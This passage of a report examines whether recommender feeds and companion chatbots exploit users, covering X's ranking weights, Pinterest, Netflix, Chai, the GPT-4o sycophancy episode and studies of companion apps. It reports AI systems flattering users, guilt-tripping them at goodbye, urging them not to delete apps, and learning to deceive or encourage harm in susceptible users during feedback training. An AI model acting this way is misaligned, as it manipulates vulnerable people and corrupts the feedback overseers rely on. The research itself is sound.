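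Circumstances also shape reflection. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people with few options may adapt by expecting less, a view that the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Amartya Sen as Paternalist* discusses. A housebound person who says a chatbot is company enough may simply have stopped hoping for visitors. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommendation algorithms can influence who their users are. If so, a feed may have helped form the tastes its users judge it by. Social approval matters too, since few people like to admit they enjoy trash.

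Impulse is sometimes a better guide than resolution to what a person cares about. Suppose a trainee accountant resolves to study every evening but keeps slipping out to play in a band. The resolution may reflect her parents' wishes more than her own, and the band may be what she cares about.

These objections don't make clicks more reliable. Edelman, who writes on how to learn people's values, accepts that people know best but denies that their revealed preferences are conclusive. Narrow questions probably help. "Are you glad you spent last night on this?" leaves less room for showing off than "What sort of films do you like?", and asking on several days reduces the effect of mood.

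### The experience machine

Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is, though it may seem a firmer standard. Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. The standard objection is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1974. A machine can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return, and while connected they don't know that a machine is producing it. If pleasure were all that mattered, they should plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a study by Weijers in which 84 per cent of participants refused.

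Many philosophers took such refusals as decisive evidence against hedonism, but later experiments weakened the case. When De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine, only 13 per cent chose reality. His sample was small, but the result suggests that many people prefer to stay where they are. When Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half her life connected, 55 per cent chose the machine for her. About a third of those who refused the original offer had ignored its terms, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down.

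Shelly Kagan's version of the thought experiment compares two lives without asking anyone to switch between them. A businessman is happy because he believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In one life he is right, and in the other they are all deceiving him for their own gain. Both lives feel the same to him, yet the first seems better. The philosophers de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that a moral judgement biases the verdict in such comparisons, because only the life in touch with reality contributes something to the world.

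The housebound person's chatbot raises a similar question, although the person generally knows it is software. If they feel less lonely afterwards, a hedonist would count that as a gain. Someone who thinks being cared about matters, in addition to feeling cared about, would say something is still missing. The person's approval on reflection doesn't settle this either. On a theory that equates wellbeing with getting what one wants, people who would like to live in the experience machine are better off inside it. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble, 2016) therefore questions the usual assumption that the machine troubles only hedonists.

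Researchers can measure more than mood. Kirk and colleagues judge relationships with AI by the psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of belonging and connection). An assistant that does everything for its user could leave them cheerful but less able to manage alone. But no such measure is a neutral account of how someone's life is going, and Bernheim argues that attempts to measure wellbeing directly face "serious conceptual difficulties".

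### Persuasion, manipulation and plain good service

Someone who regrets using a product may also complain that it manipulated them. Persuading someone means giving them reasons, and coercing them means threatening a consequence so bad that no reasonable person would resist. Manipulation is neither, and philosophers don't agree on how to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups.

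Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason, often because it is hidden. This fits an unnoticed change in page layout but not nagging, which is obvious to the user. Others see manipulation as trickery that produces a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, as when an app shows a badge for a new message that doesn't exist. A third group stresses pressure that falls short of coercion, such as a streak that resets to zero when the user skips a day. Robert Noggle tries to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that both work through mistakes. The tricked person believes or feels something unwarranted, and the pressured person acts against their own better judgement.

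Good service gives people what they came for, as when a map app gets someone to the station. It can also appeal to emotion. A novelist who ends every chapter on a cliffhanger uses suspense rather than reasons to keep people reading, but suspense is why they pick up thrillers.

Engagement algorithms make manipulation harder to define because they have no intentions. An algorithm that tests thousands of notifications and keeps those that bring people back may end up with messages that would count as guilt trips if a person had written them. Some philosophers would say that manipulation doesn't require intent, and others that software can't manipulate. Michael Klenk's account seems to fit best. He defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method reveals reasons to them, which describes a company that checks only whether users came back.

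Manipulation can benefit the person manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. In contrast, a slot machine with its odds printed on the front may ruin a player without deceiving anyone.

### A working test

A test of exploitation therefore has to cover results as well as methods. A product exploits a drive when it increases use while reducing users' measured wellbeing or how much they endorse that use on reflection. Researchers can then apply the report's opening definition of exploitation without having to infer anyone's intentions, ideally by comparing users who get a feature with similar users who don't.

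Anyone judging autoplay by viewers' ratings would have to be careful with averages. Suppose autoplay lengthens an evening's viewing from 60 minutes to 75, and viewers rate the first hour at 8 out of 10 and the extra 15 minutes at 5. The average falls to 7.4, but autoplay may still have improved the evening if viewers would have rated whatever the extra minutes replaced below 5. If those minutes replaced sleep that viewers would have rated at 7, autoplay made the evening worse. Asking people about the whole evening is better than asking about the average minute.

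Endorsement and wellbeing can also conflict. Someone may disapprove of crime shows that do them no harm, or approve of a chatbot while drifting away from their friends. A fall in either counts under the test, but a fall in only one is weaker evidence than a fall in both, and researchers should report which one fell.

By this test, contraception, diet drinks and novels rarely exploit anyone. Slot machines exploit the person gambling the rent but not the tourist, so judging the whole business depends on how many players of each kind it has and whose losses pay for it. Applying the test to the housebound person would require finding out whether they are less lonely after several months, and whether they would still choose the chatbot if a neighbour offered to visit every week.

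## Do recommender systems give people what they want?

Recommender systems are the easiest of these products to test for exploitation, because X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its feed, and researchers have compared what people do on several platforms with what they say they want. The code shows that X ranks posts by the behaviour it expects from each user, which settles the second premise. It is harder to establish whether this gives people a worse feed than they would choose on reflection, and the answer seems to differ between platforms and between kinds of post.

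### How X ranks a feed

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, used the code that X released in 2025 to trace how it selects posts for the For You page. When someone opens the page, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers whose posts seem to match the user's interests. Machine-learning models score the candidates. Filters before and after the scoring remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that the system has flagged as unsafe. Finally, the software mixes the top posts with advertisements.

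The score is a sum of predictions. For each post, a model estimates the probability *p* that this user will reply, repost, like and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight *w*, which expresses how much X values that action, and adds up the results:

*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists the weights that X published in 2023 as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, so a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. In August 2026, X published new weights, which cut the reply weight to 5. The table applies both reply weights to two posts with invented probabilities, keeping the other weights unchanged.

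| Post | Reply | Repost | Like | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer at a political party | 6% | 2% | 4% | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Friend's wedding photograph | 3% | 1% | 40% | 0.62 | 0.36 |

Switching from the old weight to the new one moves the photograph above the sneer, although the posts and the predicted reactions are the same. The company chooses the weights, and that choice is a judgement about what matters. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the formula also gave a high weight to negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested", so users could improve their feeds by giving it.

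Changing the weights may alter a real feed less than this near-tie suggests. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking system and ran it on tweets about the 2024 US election. The 2026 weights left the order almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.995 between the old and new rankings. They also tried 2,083 sets of weights to see whether any would reduce the advantage of tweets that linked to unreliable news sites, and about three quarters increased it. They explain that the system ranks tweets by a sum, so enough expected likes can always make up for missing replies. A rule that held a post back unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes worked better, cutting the unreliable tweets' share of views by up to 8 per cent. However, this result comes from a simulation, and Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought, although people also reply because they are furious.

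The published code also doesn't fully describe the live feed. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the live system depends on a model, list or setting that X had not released. For example, the code's default is to reduce the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow to 75 per cent of their original value, but the live system may use a different figure.

### Rewarding what happens later

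Ranking posts by immediate reactions can be bad for business, because a post that gets a click may still discourage someone from coming back. Companies would therefore like to rank by retention, or whether users return over the following days and weeks. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain why this is difficult at Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins. Return visits are much rarer than clicks and happen later, and it is hard to know which of the many Pins in a visit brought the person back.

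The researchers looked instead for behaviour during a visit that predicted later use. They studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, and compared the roughly 4 per cent who then used Pinterest on at least three days in each of the next two weeks with the rest. Raw counts of activity were misleading because people who see more Pins also click more. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that people who clicked lightly on many topics were less likely to become regular users, while those who saved Pins and explored related ones in depth were more likely to.

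Pinterest added several rewards to its ranking on the strength of these findings. One favours Pins that lead to saves, downloads or screenshots later in the visit, and gives less credit the later the action comes:

*R* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the value of what the user does at the next step, and *γ* is a discount factor of at most 1. If *γ* is 0.9, a save at the next step counts in full and a save two steps after that counts for 81 per cent. Another reward favours Pins outside a user's established interests, provided the user engages with them. A penalty applies to Pins that people open and abandon almost at once. The final score is again a weighted sum, and Pinterest's engineers choose the weights to keep immediate engagement level while improving retention.

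In live experiments, the gains were small. The reward for later downloads and screenshots raised the number of visits with some meaningful action by 0.36 per cent and total time on the app by 0.10 per cent. The penalty at first used a one-second limit for everybody, which improved the overall averages but made occasional users less active and less likely to return. Shortening the limit for occasional users to half a second fixed the problem, and people then hid and reported fewer Pins.

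Fewer hidden Pins suggest that users liked the new feed better. But return visits are still a form of engagement, and the experiments included no question about whether users were glad of the extra visits. People return to slot machines as well as to good libraries. Coming back, like paying for a subscription, takes more of a decision than continuing a visit, though the difference may be slight for a habitual user.

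### A model with two selves

A company can misread engagement even if it only wants to make its users happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps and refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

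In their model, a user looks at one item after another and has two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead, and decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *Moreishness*, *p*, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the user carries on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
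- *Span*, *q*, is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *Value*, *v*, is the average worth of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- The *outside option*, *W*, is what the reflective self would get from doing something else for the length of one item.

While the reflective self is interested, each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That takes a further *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which is worth nothing and costs *W*. Adding the two phases together gives

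expected length of visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Utility here means the benefit as the user's reflective self judges it. If utility would be negative, the user stays away. The numbers below are invented, with *W* set to 1.

| Version of the feed | *p* | *q* | *v* | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 4 | 2.00 |
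| More moreish | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Better quality | 0 | 0.80 | 1.55 | 5 | 2.75 |

Both changes lengthen the average visit from four items to five. One halves the user's benefit and the other raises it by more than a third, but a company that sees only the length of visits can't tell which has happened. If it keeps making the original feed more moreish, visits lengthen until *p* reaches two thirds, when they average six items and the user gains nothing from them. Any further increase makes the user stop visiting, much as some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

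Moreish items may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that value rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 1.5 + *p*, and the other quantities stay as in the original feed. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 then increases utility from 2 to 3. Beyond 0.5 utility falls, but visits keep getting longer until *p* is about 0.84, where the user again gains nothing. So the same kind of optimisation can help users at first and later harm them, as with the lecture, the brake video and the shouting video.

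The model defines users' interests as what their reflective self prefers, though that self isn't always the better judge. It proves that engagement can mislead a well-meaning company, but it contains no data on real users, so it can't show how moreish actual feeds are.

### The cost of counting only choices

Engagement can be a misleading measure of what users want even when they have no conflicting desires. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a user receives two recommendations at a time and picks whichever they value more, or neither. Popular items appeal moderately to everyone, while niche items delight a small minority and mildly put off the rest. Engagement measures whether the user picked something, but not how much they enjoyed it.

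If few enough users have niche tastes, a system that maximises engagement shows two popular items every time, so users' choices never reveal who would have loved the niche ones. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that offers one item of each kind and switches to two popular ones if the user's choices suggest no taste for the niche. For a platform that puts a lot of weight on the future, the second policy lowers engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises average utility by about 53 per cent. For a platform that puts no weight on the future, it lowers engagement by 10.6 per cent, which might be enough to deter a company.

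The 53 per cent figure depends on the model's strong assumption that the rarer the minority, the more its members enjoy niche items. If one user in a hundred belongs to the minority, that user values a niche item at 99 and a popular one at 1. Almost all of the gain goes to these few people. The useful result is that when a screen has room for several items, a platform can use one to explore and lose very little.

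### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In February 2023, researchers tested how far a real feed departs from what its users want, which models can't show. They ran a preregistered experiment, with the outcomes and analysis plan published in advance, on 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then presented both sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

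The algorithm chose political tweets that were angrier and more hostile than those in the chronological feed. Of these tweets, 62 per cent expressed anger, against 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, against 38 per cent. Users also felt worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's selection. Yet the algorithm showed them more tweets from political opponents than the chronological feed did, so it did not confine them to people who agreed with them. Across all subjects, its tweets made readers both happier and angrier, but the effect on anger was more than twice as large.

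Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, that is about the difference between the 50th and 52nd percentiles. But users rated the algorithm's political tweets lower than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, or about the difference between the 50th and 43rd percentiles.

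Twitter's ranking favoured political posts that its users would, on average, rather have seen less of, which is good evidence of a gap between what people engage with and what they prefer on reflection. Users did prefer the algorithm's feed overall, but only by a small margin considering how much it increases the time they spend on the site. The experiment recorded immediate reactions to a few tweets, so it can't show whether the feed had lasting effects on anyone's politics or mood.

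Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a more recent study of X with similar results. The 715 users in the study filled in a questionnaire about their values, and posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You page than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation is that people often respond to things that annoy them, and the ranking counts the response as interest. If they are right, replies are not reliable evidence of thoughtful approval. But a post that clashes with someone's values may still be worth reading, so the Twitter users' direct answers are better evidence of unwanted content.

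### Better recommendations on Netflix and a short-video app

Netflix provides a stronger defence of recommender systems. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 8.56 million subscribers in early 2025. Aridor, Chou and their colleagues were all Netflix employees during the project. One group of subscribers kept a frozen version of the recommender for 60 days, while the other received every improvement Netflix released in that time.

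People with the improved system watched for 0.37 per cent more hours and tried 1.2 per cent more titles. They also seemed to find more titles they liked. The number they watched for at least 30 minutes on the first day, or to the end if shorter, rose by 1.3 per cent, and the number they gave a thumbs-up rose by 0.57 per cent. Recommendations shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. This resembles the discovery that Besbes and colleagues think engagement ranking neglects, except that the least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing.

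The average title matched its viewer about as well as before, though slightly less well on two of the measures. Aridor and colleagues suggest that people added titles they would not otherwise have watched, and viewers tend to like these later choices less. Even so, more viewing and more highly rated programmes look like good service. They also fit Netflix's interest in subscriptions, since the recommender uses plays and ratings as signs of whether members will stay. However, the experiment did not record what the extra viewing replaced.

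*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a spring 2022 campaign to get users of one of China's largest short-video apps to go to bed. The app has more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app added a small bonus to the clips' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users, until one of the clips had appeared in the person's feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who had the normal ranking.

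Night-time use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent during the campaign. Eight weeks after the bonus ended, night-time use was still 3.6 per cent higher. The feeds had also shifted slightly towards games and anime and away from books and current affairs.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the app had been showing some people less celebrity entertainment than they wanted. On this account, people's response to the clips revealed the unmet taste, and the system adjusted the rest of the feed accordingly. The clips may also have advertised the celebrities, which could explain some of the extra viewing. But the mix of recommended videos changed too, which suggests that the system had learned from the response. The effect is remarkably large for a single clip that only 18 per cent of the treated group received, so a replication on another app would be useful.

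The researchers describe the outcome as better matching, and people did play a larger share of the videos on offer. The campaign's stated purpose was to reduce unhealthy late-night use, but the researchers didn't measure sleep or whether users were glad to be watching at 3 a.m. The campaign clearly increased use, but without those measures nobody can say whether it exploited people or served them.

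### Can a recommender change its users' tastes?

A recommender might also change what people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) considers systems trained to maximise a reward over a long period instead of at the next click. Such a system can score well by finding what a person likes or by shifting the person's tastes towards something easier to satisfy. For example, someone with a demanding taste in documentaries might produce more engagement if they came to prefer videos of public arguments, which are more plentiful.

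Tastes could drift even without a long-term reward. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, give a simple model in which a number *x* between 0 and 1 represents a user's interest in a topic and *r* represents the content the system shows. After each recommendation,

new *x* = (1 − *α*)*x* + *αr*

where *α* is the strength of the content's influence. The system shows *r* = 1 to anyone whose interest is above 0.5 and *r* = 0 to everyone else. If *α* is 0.1, a person who starts at 0.6 moves to 0.64 after one recommendation and to about 0.86 after ten. A person who starts at 0.4 falls to about 0.14 over the same ten steps, so a modest difference between them has become a large one.

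De Pasquale and colleagues assume that engagement is proportional to *x* times *r*. The first person's engagement therefore rises with their interest, so a system rewarded for total engagement would receive more reward by increasing that interest. In their simulation, showing varied content at random reduces the drift but also lowers engagement. But the equation is based on the assumption that people come to resemble what they watch, which is the point in dispute. De Pasquale and colleagues also acknowledge that people engage with things that offend them.

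Most of the case for this worry still rests on simulation. Carroll and colleagues used past interaction data to train a model that predicts how tastes would shift under a new recommender, and tested it on simulated users. Reinforcement learning, which trains systems on rewards that build up over time, would create the incentive most directly, but De Pasquale and colleagues report that such recommenders remain largely experimental. Pinterest uses a limited version of this idea by rewarding later saves, but only those within the same visit. Wang and colleagues chose simpler training methods partly because reinforcement learning is hard to run at Pinterest's scale.

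Studies of live products have produced only limited evidence on whether recommenders change people's tastes. The short-video campaign altered feeds for weeks, but according to Luo and colleagues, the system's estimate of people's tastes changed and the tastes themselves may not have. At Pinterest, the reward for new interests raised the proportion of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content by 0.18 per cent, though some of these users may already have had the interest rather than acquired it. To tell which happened, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different recommenders and measure their tastes outside the app before and afterwards.

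A recommender that changes people's tastes does not necessarily exploit them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against preventing all such changes, because users often consent to them. Someone who asks a music app to help them get into jazz, for example, wants their taste to change. A change is harmful when the person would have refused it if asked, and engagement records alone can't distinguish these changes from the ones people would have accepted.

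## Why do chatbots come to encourage attachment?

A chatbot writes its own replies, whereas a feed can only choose among existing posts, so training can change how warmly a chatbot greets people, how often it agrees with them and how it responds when they say goodbye. People need little encouragement to become attached. Kirk and colleagues retell the story of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. Its creator's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

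Some attachment would therefore form even if no company tried to produce it. Kirk and colleagues examine how training can add to it through social reward hacking. They define this as an AI's use of social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions for a short-term reward, such as a longer conversation, a personal disclosure or a high rating, at the expense of the user's long-term wellbeing. The definition excludes a warm reply that prolongs a conversation and leaves the user better off.

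Excessive flattery and agreement can arise as a by-product of training a model to win approval. Some chatbots have also used emotional tactics to stop people ending the relationship. On the companion app Replika, for example, chatbots urged users not to delete the app. Attachment can also keep people from leaving without any persuasion. Some users grieved when a companion service closed, and people who expect to grieve will be slow to leave.

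### Personality, ratings and revenue

Companies choose much of a chatbot's personality directly. Replika advertises "the AI companion who cares", and Kirk and colleagues quote its chief executive asking how anyone could fail to love something that is always there and never criticises. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), in the New York Times, reports that an OpenAI team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had turned it from a prudent robot into a warm, empathetic friend. A chatbot that remembers a user's argument with their sister last week gives a stronger impression of a relationship and is harder to replace.

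In training on human feedback, the model then writes several answers, people or a program that predicts their judgements score them, and the model is adjusted to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A single reply is usually rated within seconds. Someone who asks whether to resign can rate an encouraging answer highly at once, but may not find out for months whether it was good advice.

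A company can also train a chatbot for retention, or test several versions and release the one that brings the most people back. Such testing can favour a clingy version even if nobody set out to make one.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. Advertising income grows with the time users spend in the app, but a subscriber pays the same however long they chat, and each extra message uses computing power that the company pays for. A subscription business therefore has less reason to prolong conversations, but plenty of reason to encourage users to see the chatbot as a friend they would lose by cancelling.

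### Chai's experiments with engagement

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an unusually open account of optimising a companion app, Chai, for engagement. The researchers started with a small language model and trained it further on novels, because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. They built a reward model, a second program that predicts how engaging a reply will be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score.

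The reward model learned from users' behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. By that definition, a remark that kept the user up talking was more engaging than a "sleep well" after which they went to bed without replying.

Another version predicted whether the user would press a button to ask for a different reply, which suggests dissatisfaction. Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared these groups with one whose chatbot had no reward model.

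| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest gain in retention. The gap in retention between the first two versions is only about twice its margin of error, so chance may account for some of it. But the gap fits the distinction between a conversation that is hard to end and one that people want to come back to. According to the paper's summary, conversations were up to 70 per cent longer and this translated into a retention gain of more than 30 per cent, but the version with that gain lengthened conversations by only 17 per cent.

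Irvine and colleagues regarded engagement as the right goal for a social chatbot because they assumed that people talk for longer when they enjoy it. Their experiments show that a company can optimise a companion chatbot to increase its use, even with the crude models of 2023. They did not measure loneliness, sleep or whether users were glad of the extra time, so it remains unclear whether the chatbots harmed anyone.

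### Learning which users to influence

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when some users reward a chatbot's bad behaviour. The researchers took a model that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use and gave it better ratings if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of retraining, the chatbot was encouraging them.

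Most real users would presumably not reward such advice, so the researchers made only 2 per cent of the simulated users susceptible. The model learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest. If 98 of 100 users reward sound advice and two reward encouragement, a model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98 thumbs up, while one that tells the users apart and tailors its advice gets all 100. Being in a small minority therefore protects vulnerable people only if the model cannot identify them from what they write. In the experiment, background notes hinted that the susceptible users were gullible or over-dependent, but the result held without those hints.

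The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data had little effect on the harmful advice, even when it made up to three quarters of the total, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. But in a setting where a booking tool kept failing, filtering changed the form of the deception, and the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead of telling them that their booking had gone through.

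These results depend on simulated users whom the researchers instructed to give flawed feedback. The experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. That is far below 2 per cent, but with 800 million weekly users it comes to about 1.2 million people, not all of whom would reward harmful replies.

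Ratings from paid annotators carry less of this risk, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training led models to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions.

### The GPT-4o episode

Something similar but milder happened in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

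OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

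Before the update was released, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but automated tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release. It gave the users' response more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four said that users of this version were more likely to come back every day, and that this helped it beat the other candidates. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going. OpenAI then went back to a March version that Sam Altman had also called too sycophantic, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

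Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky. Thumbs-down ratings may be more useful, since OpenAI found that they usually indicate a problem. Chai's experiments offer some support for treating praise and complaints differently. Reward models trained to avoid replies rated one or two stars out of four lengthened conversations by about 9 or 10 per cent, while one trained to favour four-star replies had no clear effect. Chai's users gave four stars to 84 per cent of the replies they rated, so that rating carried little information.

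### What OpenAI has changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's personality block a release even when user data looked good. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with the less validating GPT-5. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said the company had changed how it used feedback. OpenAI's safety researchers had proposed such reminders months earlier. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* says some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small and not rigorous enough.

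OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, cut responses that fell short of the company's standard by 65 to 80 per cent. The company also introduced a test for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. By May 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) included mental health tests in which simulated users pressured the model. These tests should catch more problems than single questions can. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that researchers outside the company also judged GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations and responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

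OpenAI remained under commercial pressure to increase use. It says that it does not aim to hold people's attention and that less time in the product is often a sign of success, but it still tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality.

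Some users had wanted GPT-4o back all along, and people attached to it protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model altogether in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100,000 people still used it every day. In October 2026, *Egy korszak véget ér*, published by the Hungarian outlet PCWPlus, reported that OpenAI was increasingly emphasising getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong.

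### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied how chatbots respond when users say goodbye, a moment when the user's wishes are unusually clear. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations contained a goodbye, and in the longest conversations the share could exceed half. The researchers then held 200 conversations on each of six popular companion apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o wrote the user's side of four exchanges, then the researchers sent a preset farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply.

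Of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps, 37.4 per cent were manipulative by the researchers' definition. Some suggested the user was leaving too soon, tempted them with a reason to stay or claimed that the chatbot would suffer. Others demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai.

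The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts. The researchers had chosen it as a contrast because it focuses on wellness, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. The result shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without manipulating them, but one app isn't enough to tell which of its differences from the others was responsible.

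Three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults tested the effects of such replies. In one, 1,161 people chatted with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

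| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement is based on the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply. It is so large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages. The "one more thing" reply kept people chatting about 80 seconds longer.

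Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. The "one more thing" reply made people curious. Anger led people to send more messages, often to tell the chatbot off, but not to stay longer. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100, while how much people expected to enjoy continuing stayed at about 57. The reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it did not depend on an established bond. Many people stayed out of politeness. Among those who replied to a manipulative message, three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

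In this case, engagement rose without a matching rise in enjoyment, and against a wish the user had just expressed. But the participants were paid and new to the chatbot, and a delay of a minute or so is a small harm. Users who are attached to a chatbot might react more strongly or less strongly.

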